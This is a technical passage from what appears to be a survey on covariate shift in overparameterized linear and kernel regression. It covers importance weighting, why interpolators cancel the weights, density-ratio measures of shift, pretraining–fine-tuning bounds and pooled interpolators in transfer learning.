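One way to choose the penalty without target labels is to estimate those labels. In 2023 Wang proposed fitting a first model to source data with a small penalty and using its predictions as pseudo-labels for the target inputs. The method then fits candidate models with different penalties and keeps the one that best matches the pseudo-labels. The small penalty keeps the bias of the pseudo-labels low, and much of their noise averages out in the comparison. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) extends the method to kernel versions of generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Its guarantees require pure covariate shift, since source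 labels may otherwise be misleading about the target.

Overparameterized regression is a problem for this approach because a small explicit penalty doesn't guarantee a small total penalty. With p = 2n and equal source variances, even an interpolator recovers only half of each coefficient on average. Its pseudo-labels would be about half the right size, so matching them would favour strong shrinkage on the target where the best penalty is −0.16n. Pseudo-labels are more promising when the first model has little bias along the directions that matter on the target, as in the running example with signal only in the major directions.

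*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages several candidate models instead of selecting one. Its criterion for choosing the weights uses unlabelled target inputs to measure how far the averaged coefficients are from those of a reference model. One of its theorems covers a correctly specified linear model in which every candidate would recover the true coefficients exactly if the labels had no noise. Exact recovery requires at least as many examples as coefficients, so the theorem doesn't apply to interpolators with p > n.

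## Reweighting the training data and why exact fitting cancels it

Unlabelled target inputs show which training examples resemble the target. The classic way to use this information is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio

w(x) = (target density at x)/(source density at x).

Under covariate shift, an input has the same distribution of labels on both sides, so for any loss ℓ,

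E_S[w(x)ℓ] = E_T[ℓ],

where the averages are over the source and the target. The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss, even though every label comes from the source.

In 2000 Shimodaira showed that weighting corrects the fit when the model can't represent the truth. Suppose the truth is y = x², the model is y = bx, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target has density 2x there. Unweighted least squares tends to a slope of 0.75, while weighting by w(x) = 2x gives 0.80, the best slope for the target. If the model is correctly specified, however, no weighted version is asymptotically better than ordinary maximum likelihood. In that case, weighting a linear regression with more examples than coefficients and equally noisy labels leaves the estimate unbiased and can only raise its variance.

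### Why the weights cancel

Give every training example a positive weight w_i and minimize ∑ w_i(y_i − x_iᵀb)². With p > n and linearly independent inputs, the minimum is zero, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is. The solutions are therefore exactly the vectors with Xb = y, whatever the weights, and the shortest of them is still θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Weights matter when a model has to fit some examples worse in order to fit others better, and an interpolator never has to. (A weight of zero is different, because it removes a constraint. Discarding examples does change the interpolator.)

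A ridge penalty brings the weights back. If D is the diagonal matrix of weights, the weighted ridge solution is

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τD⁻¹)⁻¹y,

so each example has its own penalty τ/w_i. When the minor directions act like an implicit penalty s, example i ends up with an effective weight proportional to 1/(s + τ/w_i) in the fit of the major coefficients. In the running example with n = 100, s is 10. With τ = 10, an example with a nominal weight of 10 counts only 1.8 times as much as an example with weight 1. With τ = 100 it counts 5.5 times as much, but with equal weights a penalty that large would shrink the major coefficients by more than half.

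Exact fitting cancels the weights even when the linear model is wrong, which is when weighting is most useful. Shamir showed that the interpolator then behaves as if each example were weighted in inverse proportion to the squared length of its input's minor part. These weights don't depend on the target distribution, and multiplying the losses by density ratios doesn't change them.

Chen and colleagues study the same formula for kernel ridge regression when n and p grow in proportion, and describe weighting as data-dependent regularization. The weights change only the diagonal of the kernel matrix, not the similarities between different examples. Suitable weights can lower their upper bound on the variance, but their illustration makes all the weights small, which amounts to raising the ridge penalty. Near interpolation, their bound on the bias includes a term of constant order that no choice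 of weights reduces. The bias can vanish if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows and the true function and density ratio meet further conditions. These results are only upper bounds, so they don't show that density-ratio weights do better than equal ones.

### Gradient descent and changing weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the cancellation result to weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) The extension covers most versions of distributionally robust optimization, which keeps raising the weight of examples or groups with high loss.

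With or without weights, each gradient step changes the coefficients by a linear combination of the training inputs, so they always equal the starting point plus such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one vector of this form fits every label, so every weighting scheme that reaches zero training error from the same starting point ends at the same coefficients. Zhai and colleagues prove that training does reach zero error if the weights converge to positive values and the steps are small enough. They tested this with a 784-dimensional linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a robust method that reweights groups all converged to the same coefficients.

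The weights do affect how the model reaches an exact fit. If the training inputs were perpendicular and equally long, each example's error would shrink exponentially at a rate proportional to its weight. When the error on an example with weight 10 had fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error on an example with weight 1 would still be at 63%. This explains why the effect of weighting faded as training continued in experiments Byrd and Lipton published in 2019, and why stopping early can preserve some of it.

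For wide neural networks, Zhai and colleagues prove that weighted and unweighted training give nearly the same predictions, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof relies on the network behaving almost like a linear model throughout training, so the result may not apply to networks that learn new features. They also show that weak regularization doesn't make weighting effective. If the regularized, weighted network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unregularized, unweighted network by at most order √ε. Weighting can therefore change the predictions substantially only if the network fits its training labels less closely.

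### Classification losses that keep the weights

In classification, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the argument about zero loss doesn't apply directly. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent makes its coefficients grow without bound while their direction converges. That direction maximizes the smallest margin, where an example's margin is its score multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that fixed weights on the training examples don't change this direction, and Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training.

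Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the shape of the loss. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight w thus shifts the margin m by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like 1/m^α, the weight rescales the margin by a factor of w^(−1/α), an effect that persists as margins grow. Gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimizes ∑ w_i/m_i^α, which depends on the weights even though the classifier gets every training example right.

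Their theory covers two classes with M times as many training examples in one as in the other, and equal numbers in the target. The unbiased weight for the smaller class is M, but with α = 1 their guarantee requires a weight of about M³. In very high dimensions, an example's margin m is roughly proportional to its coefficient in the fitted classifier. The gradient makes that coefficient proportional to w/m², where w is the example's weight, so m grows like w^(1/3). The two classes therefore influence the classifier equally when w^(1/3) = M, or w = M³. With such weights, the target error goes to zero in a regime where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

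Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks to fit their training labels exactly, on photographs with ten cats for every dog and on portraits with groups of very uneven size. Weighting had little effect with the usual cross-entropy loss but raised accuracy with the polynomial loss, which outperformed cross-entropy by up to 9%. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. Discarding examples from the larger groups was also competitive.

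The theory and the experiment on cats and dogs concern label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In the portraits, the mix of groups within each class also changes. None of these results helps with regression. Squared error has its minimum at a finite point, and replacing it with another smooth loss that is zero only at an exact fit would lead gradient descent to the same interpolator. In regression, the weights matter only if the model does not fit the training data exactly, which can be arranged with a penalty, early stopping or principal component regression, for example.

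### When every interpolating classifier fails

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a broader negative result about classifiers meant to work across groups, such as patients from different hospitals. Each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y(μ_c + aμ_s) + noise,

where μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular. The core signal μ_c is the same in every group, while the strength a of the spurious signal μ_s varies between −1 and 1. Training data come from two groups, one with a = 1 and the other with a second value a_2, and the learning method knows which group each example belongs to. The robust error is the error rate at the worst possible a.

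For suitable dimensions and signal strengths, each of the following results holds with probability at least 99%. A simple method that doesn't interpolate achieves a robust error as small as desired. Some classifiers separate the training data with a sizable margin. But any method that separates the data with more than a prescribed margin, which may be tiny, has a robust error of at least 1/2, no better than random guessing.

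Fitting an example forces the classifier to use it. In very high dimension, only classifiers of the form ∑ c_i y_i x_i matter. The noise parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular, so getting example i right by a clear margin requires a positive c_i. If C_1 and C_2 are the sums of these coefficients over the two groups, the classifier contains the spurious signal in proportion to C_1 + a_2C_2, which can't be zero when a_2 ≥ 0 and the coefficients are positive. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, some value of a then cancels out whatever the classifier has learned. A classifier pointing along μ_c would also separate the training data and be robust, but no method can identify it from the sample.

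The successful method has two stages:

1. On half of the data, average y·x within each group to get one classifier per group, b_1 and b_2.
2. On the other half, choose the combination v_1b_1 + v_2b_2 that scores best, subject to giving positive examples the same average score in both groups.

With enough data, the constraint forces v_1 + a_2v_2 towards zero. For a_2 = 1/2, the combination is b_2 − b_1/2, which removes the spurious signal and keeps half of the core signal. But this combination gives negative coefficients to examples from the first group, which interpolation rules out.

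Wald and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 800 examples from one group and 100 from the other. Several popular penalties meant to make classifiers robust worked in low dimension, but their advantage disappeared once the models interpolated. On photographs of birds against land or water, a penalty meant to equalize error rates between backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every label. The same penalty reduced the gap in error rates by an average of 20% at any number of features when it was used in the second stage of the two-stage method.

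Both the distribution of inputs and the relation between input and label change with a, so this is not pure covariate shift. If the noise has variance ν² in each coordinate, the log-odds of a positive label given x are 2xᵀ(μ_c + aμ_s)/ν². Relying on μ_s is therefore right in the first group but wrong where a is negative. The theorem doesn't imply that interpolation fails under covariate shift, where the correct prediction for a given input stays the same.

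### Density ratios and covariances as measures of shift

Density ratios also serve as a measure of how severe a shift is. If the ratio never exceeds B, then for linear regression

target excess risk = E_S[w(x)(xᵀδ)²] ≤ B · source excess risk.

This holds for every estimator, including interpolators, so benign overfitting persists under any covariate shift with a bounded density ratio, even without weighting. The bound also implies that the variance in any direction grows by at most a factor of B.

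A fixed bound is a lot to ask in high dimension. For Gaussian inputs whose variance changes by a factor r in one direction, the average squared density ratio on the source is

V² = 1/√(r(2 − r)) for r < 2,

and infinite for larger r. Independent directions multiply. In the running example with n = 100 and 10,000 minor directions, raising every minor variance by 10% gives V² ≈ 7 × 10²¹. Lowering every minor variance by 10% gives the same value, although the first shift raises the noise error from those directions from 0.01σ² to 0.011σ² and the second lowers it to 0.009σ². Density ratios measure how easily one could tell the two distributions apart, and 10,000 tiny differences make that very easy. The covariances measure what the shift does to a linear prediction.

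By the same calculation, a typical training example would have a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the 10% rise, and the largest of the 100 weights would often exceed all the others combined. So even if a penalty made the weights affect the fit, the result would depend on very few examples.

Covariances are enough only because the model is linear. Without such a restriction, the target may include regions where the source data provide no information, so density-based measures are needed. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022, *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*) compare the probabilities that the source and target distributions assign to small balls. They show that this comparison determines the best worst-case convergence rate for functions of a given smoothness.

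Ball-based measures can become infinite when the inputs are unbounded. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (March 2026) instead averages the source density raised to the power −γ over target inputs. Let γ* be the value of γ above which this average is infinite. For functions with bounded slope, the target error of a nearest-neighbor method falls as n^(−min(γ*, 2/(2 + p))), up to logarithmic factors. The theory excludes Gaussian inputs because their tails are too light.

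The measures can differ widely. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and exponentially distributed, and the target mean is twice the source mean. Then V² is infinite, yet γ* is 1/2, so the guaranteed rate for functions of bounded slope only drops from n^(−2/3) to n^(−1/2). For a line through the origin fitted by least squares, the error rises by a factor of four, the ratio of the second moments, but the rate doesn't change.

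### What a worst-case rate means for one interpolator

A minimax rate is the best worst-case guarantee that any method can give. It limits interpolators only in that none can beat it on every problem in the class. A given interpolator may still do much better on a particular problem, such as one with all its signal in the major directions. The guarantee applies only to methods that attain the rate.

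*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies kernel regression with density ratios of at most B. It shows that unweighted kernel ridge regression attains the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, provided that its penalty falls as B rises. If the kernel's feature variances on the target decay as 1/j², this rate is (σ²B/n)^(2/3). Least squares restricted to functions no larger in norm than the truth is also optimal without a shift, but can do far worse with one. When B grows like n^(2/3), its worst-case error stays above a constant, while that of ridge regression falls roughly as n^(−2/9). Weighting becomes useful in this analysis when the density ratio is unbounded but V² is finite, and the paper then caps the weights at √(nV²) to control the variance.

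An interpolator has no penalty to adjust, so these guarantees don't apply to it. The inequality above still bounds its target error by B times its source error. For B = 1,000, this bound allows a thousandfold increase, whereas the optimal rate for this kernel rises only a hundredfold.

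## Pretraining on source data and fine-tuning on a little target data

A few labelled target examples can reveal a coefficient that the source data barely showed, whereas unlabelled target inputs can't, and reweighting leaves an interpolator unchanged. The usual approach is to train on plentiful source data (pretraining) and then continue training on the labelled target examples (fine-tuning). Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, bound the target error when stochastic gradient descent is used for both stages. Below, M is the number of source examples and N the number of target examples, not the width of a network.

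### One pass over each data set

For each example, stochastic gradient descent updates the coefficients by

b ← b + γ_t x(y − xᵀb),

where γ_t is the step size. Wu and colleagues start from b = 0 and use each source example once. The step size starts at γ and halves after every M/log M steps, so with M = 1,000 and a base-2 logarithm there are about ten phases of 100 steps. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained coefficients with a new initial step size γ′, which halves after every N/log N steps. (The published formula has log M and log N steps between halvings, but the proofs use M/log M and N/log N.) The bounds depend on the effective sample sizes M_eff = M/log M and N_eff = N/log N.

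A single pass over the training data does not interpolate it. Each step multiplies the current example's residual by 1 − γ_t‖x‖², where γ_t is the step size. The upper bound requires the initial step sizes for pretraining and fine-tuning to be below 1/(4αV), where V is the larger of the source and target total input variances and α depends on the tails of the inputs (α = 3 for Gaussian inputs). With Gaussian inputs, a typical step therefore removes at most about a twelfth of the residual, and training never returns to that example. Repeating passes until the training error reached zero would instead lead to the minimum-norm interpolator.

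The analysis is still part of the same theory. The dimension can exceed the number of examples or be infinite, and the coefficients are again a combination of the training inputs. Each step also adds some label noise to the coefficients, and how much this noise increases the target error depends on the source and target variances in much the same way as for an interpolator.

### The step size as implicit regularization

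Suppose there are no target examples, and the source and target covariance matrices share their eigenvectors. On average, each step multiplies the missing part of the i-th coefficient by 1 − γ_tλ_i. The step sizes add up to about 2γM_eff, so a share of about exp(−2γM_effλ_i) of the coefficient is still missing after pretraining. Pretraining therefore largely learns the directions with λ_i ≥ 1/(γM_eff). Let J be the set of these directions.

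Each step also adds noise of variance γ_t²λ_iσ² to the i-th coefficient. In an unlearned direction the noise simply accumulates, to about σ²M_effγ²λ_i. In a learned direction, later steps erase earlier noise, and the two effects balance at a variance of about γ_tσ²/2. With a constant step size, more data would never reduce this noise. Halving the step size lowers it until the steps are too small to have much effect in that direction, at γ_t ≈ 1/(M_effλ_i), and the remaining variance is of order σ²/(M_effλ_i). Weighting by the target variances gives

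σ² [ (1/M_eff) ∑_{i∈J} λ̃_i/λ_i + M_effγ² ∑_{i∉J} λ̃_iλ_i ],

which is the variance bound that Wu and colleagues prove. Apart from the logarithm in M_eff, it is the interpolator's variance bound with 1/s replaced by γ.

| | Minimum-norm interpolator | One pass of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | nλ_i above s | M_effλ_i above 1/γ |
| Noise in a learned coefficient | σ²/(nλ_i) | σ²/(M_effλ_i) |
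| Noise in an unlearned coefficient | σ²nλ_i/s² | σ²M_effγ²λ_i |
| Share of a coefficient missed | s/(s + nλ_i) | exp(−2γM_effλ_i) |

The reciprocal of the step size γ therefore has the same role as s, the sum of the minor variances. The source distribution determines s for an interpolator, whereas the user of gradient descent chooses γ, provided that 1/γ exceeds a multiple of the total source variance. Because that total includes s, gradient descent always regularizes more strongly than the interpolator.

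Avoiding an exact fit is not enough to make a model safe. In the running example with a target variance of 1 in every direction, the interpolator's noise error is about σ²√n. With the largest step size that the theory allows on the source, the error from a single pass is more than 100 times smaller, but it still grows like √n/log n. (The published result for source data alone states the limit on γ in terms of the target's total variance, but the proof needs only the source's.)

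A smaller step size helps more than a larger ridge penalty, at least for very large samples. Ridge regression fails to recover a fraction of each major coefficient proportional to the penalty, whereas for gradient descent that fraction is exponentially small in γM_eff. In this example, a step size of order log n/M_eff makes the target error fall like 1/√n, up to logarithms, while no ridge penalty makes it fall faster than n^(−1/4). Because of the logarithms, ridge regression can still have lower error at smaller n. With n = 10,000, σ² = 0.1 and ‖θ‖ = 1, the same approximations give a target error of about 0.09 for the best step size and about 0.06 for the best ridge penalty.

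### What fine-tuning adds to the bound

Fine-tuning multiplies the error left in the i-th coefficient by f_i, which is about exp(−2γ′N_effλ̃_i). It therefore corrects the directions with large target variance first. Let K be the set of directions with λ̃_i ≥ 1/(γ′N_eff), which fine-tuning largely learns. When source and target share eigenvectors, the variance bound becomes a constant times

σ² (D_S/M_eff + D_T/N_eff), where

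D_S = ∑_{i∈J} f_i²λ̃_i/λ_i + (γM_eff)² ∑_{i∉J} f_i²λ̃_iλ_i and

D_T = |K| + (γ′N_eff)² ∑_{i∉K} λ̃_i².

D_S and D_T are effective dimensions. D_S measures how much of the pretraining noise remains after fine-tuning and affects error on the target. Without fine-tuning, every f_i is 1 and the D_S term is the earlier bound. D_T measures the noise that the target labels add. It counts the directions that fine-tuning learns and adds a smaller amount for each of the others.

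The main part of the bias is

∑ λ̃_i f_i² q_i² θ_i²,

where q_i is the share of the coefficient that pretraining missed. Signal is lost only if both stages miss it. The remaining bias terms treat unlearned signal as extra label noise. They have the same effective dimensions, with the strength of that signal in place of σ².

A larger fine-tuning step size γ′ reduces every f_i but increases D_T. Setting γ′ to zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so fine-tuning with the best step size is never worse than pretraining alone.

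Target labels can recover the signal missed in an earlier example (n = 100, k = 10), where the target adds variance 1 along one minor direction with true coefficient 1, and source data alone leave an error of about 1. By the approximations above, fine-tuning on 400 target examples with γ′ = 1/42 leaves about a tenth of the coefficient unlearned, which contributes 0.01 to the error. With σ² = 0.1, noise in the 11 learned directions adds about 0.02. (The theorem's limit on γ′ is about six times stricter, so its guarantee would need more examples.)

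A matrix version of the upper bound holds even when the source and target eigenvectors differ. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues has the same variance terms and the same main bias term. The remaining bias terms partly differ, but the two bounds still agree up to a constant factor if the eigenvectors are shared and the signal is not much stronger than the noise. This signal condition applies both to the source and to the part of the target signal that pretraining leaves unlearned. For the variance, the constants in the proofs differ by a factor of several thousand, so the bounds predict how the error scales much better than they predict its size.

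### How many source examples replace N target examples

Wu and colleagues compare pretraining on M source examples alone with training on N target examples alone, using the best step size for each. For shared eigenvectors and a bounded ratio of signal to noise, pretraining is at most a constant factor worse if M_eff is at least of order

N_eff² · max_{i∈K} (λ̃_i/λ_i) / D_T,

where K and D_T now describe training on the target examples. D_T is at least 1 when N is large. Order N² source examples, up to logarithms, are therefore enough whenever the source varies at least about as much as the target in every direction that N target examples could teach.

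The square comes from using a small step size to control noise. Each term of the variance bound for pretraining is at most σ²γλ̃_i, whether or not pretraining learns the corresponding direction, so the total is at most σ²γ·tr(Σ_T). Keeping this total below the target-only noise of about σ²D_T/N_eff requires γ to be at most D_T/(N_eff·tr(Σ_T)), which falls like 1/N if D_T stays fixed. With steps N times smaller, learning the same coefficients takes N times as many examples.

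This argument shows that N² examples suffice, not that they are necessary. For example, N source examples are enough if the source and target are identical. Choosing the best step size for the target requires some knowledge of the target, which someone with only source data may not have.

With some target data for fine-tuning, the maximum of λ̃_i/λ_i no longer has to include the directions with the largest target variance, because fine-tuning alone can learn them. The source data only needs to cover directions whose target variance is too small to learn from the few fine-tuning examples but large enough to matter. This range of directions shrinks as N grows.

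### A problem that needs both data sets

Wu and colleagues construct a case in which pretraining and fine-tuning together need far less data than either alone. For small ε and σ² = 1, the variances and coefficients are as follows.

| | Source variance | Target variance | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | ε² | 1 | 1 |
| Direction 2 | 1 | √ε | 1 |
| About 2/√ε further directions | 0 | √ε | 0 |

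The goal is a target excess risk of order ε. If ε = 0.0001, direction 1 has source variance 10⁻⁸, and direction 2 and about 200 others each have target variance 0.01.

Training on target data alone takes many examples because nothing distinguishes direction 2 from those other directions. A step size large enough to learn its coefficient also fits noise in all of them. The noise in about 200 coefficients, whose directions each have target variance 0.01, adds a total error of roughly 200/N_eff. Reducing this error to 0.0001 takes about two million effective examples.

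Using source data alone is impractical for direction 1. Wu and colleagues prove that order ε^(−2) examples are necessary, but their variance bound implies that far more are needed. Even after pretraining has learned the coefficient, noise from pretraining contributes 1/(M_effε²) to the target error, which is below ε only if M_eff exceeds ε^(−3), or a trillion.

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning avoids both problems. In pretraining, with a step size of order 1, the model learns the coefficient of direction 2 from about 10,000 effective source examples. This adds no noise to the further directions, because the source has no variance there. In fine-tuning, with the tiny step size γ′ = ε, the model learns the coefficient of direction 1 from about 184,000 effective target examples. The other coefficients barely change, and the noise in them adds only about 0.00005 to the error.

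| Target error ε | Target only | Source only | Both: source + target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10² + 9 × 10² |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁴ + 1.8 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ + 2.8 × 10⁷ |

These effective sample sizes are orders of magnitude that omit constants. The saving over target data alone is polynomial in 1/ε, but a logarithmic factor in the fine-tuning stage cancels it at an error of 0.01.

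### Simulations with increasingly misaligned variances

Wu and colleagues also simulated problems in 200 dimensions. Direction i had target variance i^(−1.5) and source variance i^(−2), except that they reversed the order of the first k source variances, so the direction with the largest target variance had source variance 1/k². The first k true coefficients were 1, the rest were 1/i, and σ² was 1. They pretrained on 5,000 source examples, fine-tuned on varying numbers of target examples, tuned all step sizes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

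With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on the same number of target examples. With k = 10, pretraining alone was clearly worse, but a small amount of fine-tuning eliminated the difference. With k = 20, fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training from scratch.

The sum of λ̃_i/λ_i over the first k directions, which is about 33, 153 and 700 for the three problems, accounts for this order. Even least squares on those k directions alone, fitted to 5,000 source examples, would have a target noise error of about 0.007, 0.03 and 0.14. The simulations support the idea that alignment matters, but they don't test the overparameterized case, because the source data had 25 times as many examples as dimensions.

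### Faster rates and better algorithms

Later results show how pessimistic N² can be for training on source data alone. *The Optimality of (Accelerated) SGD for High-Dimensional Quadratic Optimization* (2024) identified problems without covariate shift on which stochastic gradient descent achieves the best possible worst-case rate, with or without momentum (carrying part of each step over into the next). Liu and colleagues extended this to covariate shift.

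In one example, the source variances are i^(−2) and the target variances are i^(−1.5), as in the simulations but without the reversal, and θ can be any vector of length at most 1. The rates of Liu and colleagues imply that the worst-case target error falls like M^(−1/2) with M source examples and like N^(−0.6) with N target examples, up to logarithmic factors. Matching N target examples therefore takes on the order of N^1.2 source examples, whereas the condition of Wu and colleagues requires about N^1.8. For N = 10,000, that is roughly 60,000 source examples instead of 16 million.

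Liu and colleagues also show when a better algorithm would help. If both covariances are known, convex optimization can find a linear estimator whose worst-case target error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Gradient descent only roughly approximates such an estimator. For source variances i^(−a), they measure the difficulty of the signal by a number s (not the sum of minor variances). At s = 1 the length of θ is bounded, and smaller values allow larger coefficients in weak directions. For a family of target variances that follow a power of the source variances, plain gradient descent is optimal up to logarithmic factors if s ≥ 1 − 1/a. Momentum lets training learn more directions, which extends the range to s > (a − 1)²/(a(2a − 1)). For a = 2, the threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/6.

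Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, ask when two-stage training improves the rate, not just the constant. They pretrain by ridge regression, then fine-tune by either one pass of gradient descent or ridge regression that penalizes squared distance from the pretrained coefficients. Source variances fall as i^(−a) and target variances as i^(−b). Combining the data sets beats the best rate from either alone only if b exceeds a by more than 1 and M lies in a certain range below N. In that range, their formula for the two-stage ridge error has the best worst-case rate that any method using both data sets can guarantee. Fine-tuning by gradient descent also achieves this rate, which they prove using the bound of Wu and colleagues.

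With a = 2, b = 6 and the signal used in the simulations, the range runs from about N^0.51 to N. For M = N^0.75, the best rates are N^(−0.88) from target data alone and N^(−0.75) from source data alone, while the two stages together achieve N^(−0.94), a modest improvement. Simulations in 50,000 dimensions closely followed the formula.

The source penalty that achieves this rate is of order M^(1−a), which doesn't depend on the target, so one pretrained model can serve many targets. Other penalties may do equally well. The source variances after the first M also sum to order M^(1−a), so the explicit penalty is no larger in order than the implicit penalty of an interpolator. With this penalty, the number of learned directions is proportional to M, and the noise error on the source stays of order σ² however much data there is. The target variances fall so much faster than the source variances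 that ∑ λ̃_i/λ_i is finite, and the pretrained model's noise error on the target is of order σ²/M. A model that overfits badly on its source distribution can therefore be a good starting point for fine-tuning.

Someone who tuned pretraining to minimize source error would miss this and choose a larger penalty. In language models, tuning on pretraining loss can instead lead to too small a penalty. Shabanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in pretraining can improve later performance even when it raises the pretraining loss. They also pretrained the small version of GPT-2 on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python code. When source and target data grew together, the loss after a single pass of fine-tuning fell faster over part of the range than the loss from training on either data set alone. The advantage weakened with repeated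 passes over the target data. The shift from prose to code is not a pure covariate shift, so the experiment is only loosely connected to the theorem.

In all these linear models, pretraining helps by supplying accurate coefficients, and in a network it can also help by identifying which features matter. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so during fine-tuning, coefficients that pretraining left at zero move slowly at first, while nonzero ones adjust at once.

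Suppose that s of the p true coefficients are nonzero, and that pretraining found all but m of them, with the right signs and no false ones. Without label noise, order s + m log p target examples are enough to recover θ exactly, even if the pretrained coefficients have the wrong size. Ignoring constants, this is about 96 examples when p = 10,000, s = 50 and m = 5, compared with about 265 for the usual requirement of s log(p/s). With noisy labels, Declèves and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a strong enough signal, fine-tuning finds the missing coefficients before it adds any false ones. It must stop there, because continuing to an exact fit would also fit the noise. They take the pretrained coefficients as given, so the result doesn't show which covariate shifts would let pretraining find the right features.

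## Interpolators that use source and target data together

One pass of fine-tuning fits the target labels only partly. If training continues until the fit is exact, the model also fits the noise in every target label, and the benefit of the source data depends on how the model combines them with the target data.

Let M and N again be the numbers of source and target examples, with M + N < p. The source sample has inputs X_S and labels y_S, and the target sample has X_T and y_T. The pooled interpolator is the shortest vector that fits both samples:

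θ̂_pool = argmin ‖b‖ subject to X_S b = y_S and X_T b = y_T.

Giving the source or target sample more weight in the loss doesn't change the minimum-norm interpolator of the stacked data, for the same reason that importance weights cancel.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, propose a different construction:

1. Fit the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂_S to the source sample alone.
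2. Move it as little as possible to fit the target sample: θ̂_close = argmin ‖b − θ̂_S‖ subject to X_T b = y_T.

The solution is θ̂_T + (I − H)θ̂_S, where θ̂_T is the target-only interpolator and H projects onto the span of the target inputs. The target labels determine the solution's component in that span, and θ̂_S supplies the component orthogonal to it, about which the target sample contains no information. Gradient descent on the target data ends at this vector if it starts from θ̂_S and reaches zero training error.

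### Pooling when the coefficients change

Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, derive the target error of the pooled interpolator in the proportional limit. In the simplest case, all inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and only the coefficients differ, from θ on the source to θ_T = θ + g on the target. With d = p − M − N spare dimensions,

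target excess risk = (d/p)‖θ_T‖² + σ²(M + N)/d + (M/p)(1 + N/d)‖g‖².

The first term comes from signal outside the span of the training inputs, the second from label noise, and the third from source labels that follow different coefficients from the target labels. A model fit to the source sample alone would learn a share M/p of the change g. Adding the target sample rules out part of that change, but the model still has to fit the source labels, so it fits the disagreement between the samples as if it were extra noise. This multiplies the third term by 1 + N/d.

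Compared with the target-only interpolator, pooling lowers the error if

‖θ_T‖² > σ²p²/(d(p − N)) + ‖g‖²(p − M)/d.

Otherwise it causes negative transfer, meaning that the source data make the target predictions worse. This can happen even when g = 0 if the labels are noisy enough. Because (p − M)/d is greater than 1, a change with the same length as θ_T always causes negative transfer.

When the variances are unequal, the effect of the change in coefficients depends on its direction. Suppose both distributions have variance 5 along one direction and 1 along the others, with p = 600, M = 300, N = 100 and ‖g‖² = 1. If g points along the high-variance direction, it adds 4.25 to the error, compared with 0.75 when every variance is 1. About 2.37 of the 4.25 arises because the pooled model's coefficients fall between those of the source and target, and the other 1.88 because the model then fits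 the remaining disagreement as noise.

Song and colleagues prove these results for Gaussian inputs, then extend them to inputs whose coordinates are independent and have finite moments of every order. Their formulas also matched simulations with synthetic human genotypes, whose coordinates are not independent.

### Source data that help and then hurt

In *Data Integration*, a talk on the same work, Sur (2025) plots the error against the number of source examples for p = 600 and N = 100. One plotted case has σ² = 1, ‖θ_T‖² = 5 and ‖g‖² = 1. The table gives the values from the formulas.

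| Source examples M | Pooled: missed signal | Pooled: label noise | Pooled: changed coefficients | Pooled: total | Closest to source model: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.17 | 0.20 | 0 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 4.04 | 3.98 |
| 180 | 2.67 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 3.94 | 3.73 |
| 300 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 4.42 | 3.54 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 1.33 | 7.17 | 3.82 |
| 450 | 0.42 | 11.00 | 2.25 | 13.67 | 4.38 |

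The pooled error is lowest at about 180 source examples, where it is 10% below the target-only error. Beyond 295 source examples, pooling has a higher error than using the target data alone, and beyond 340 it is worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 5.

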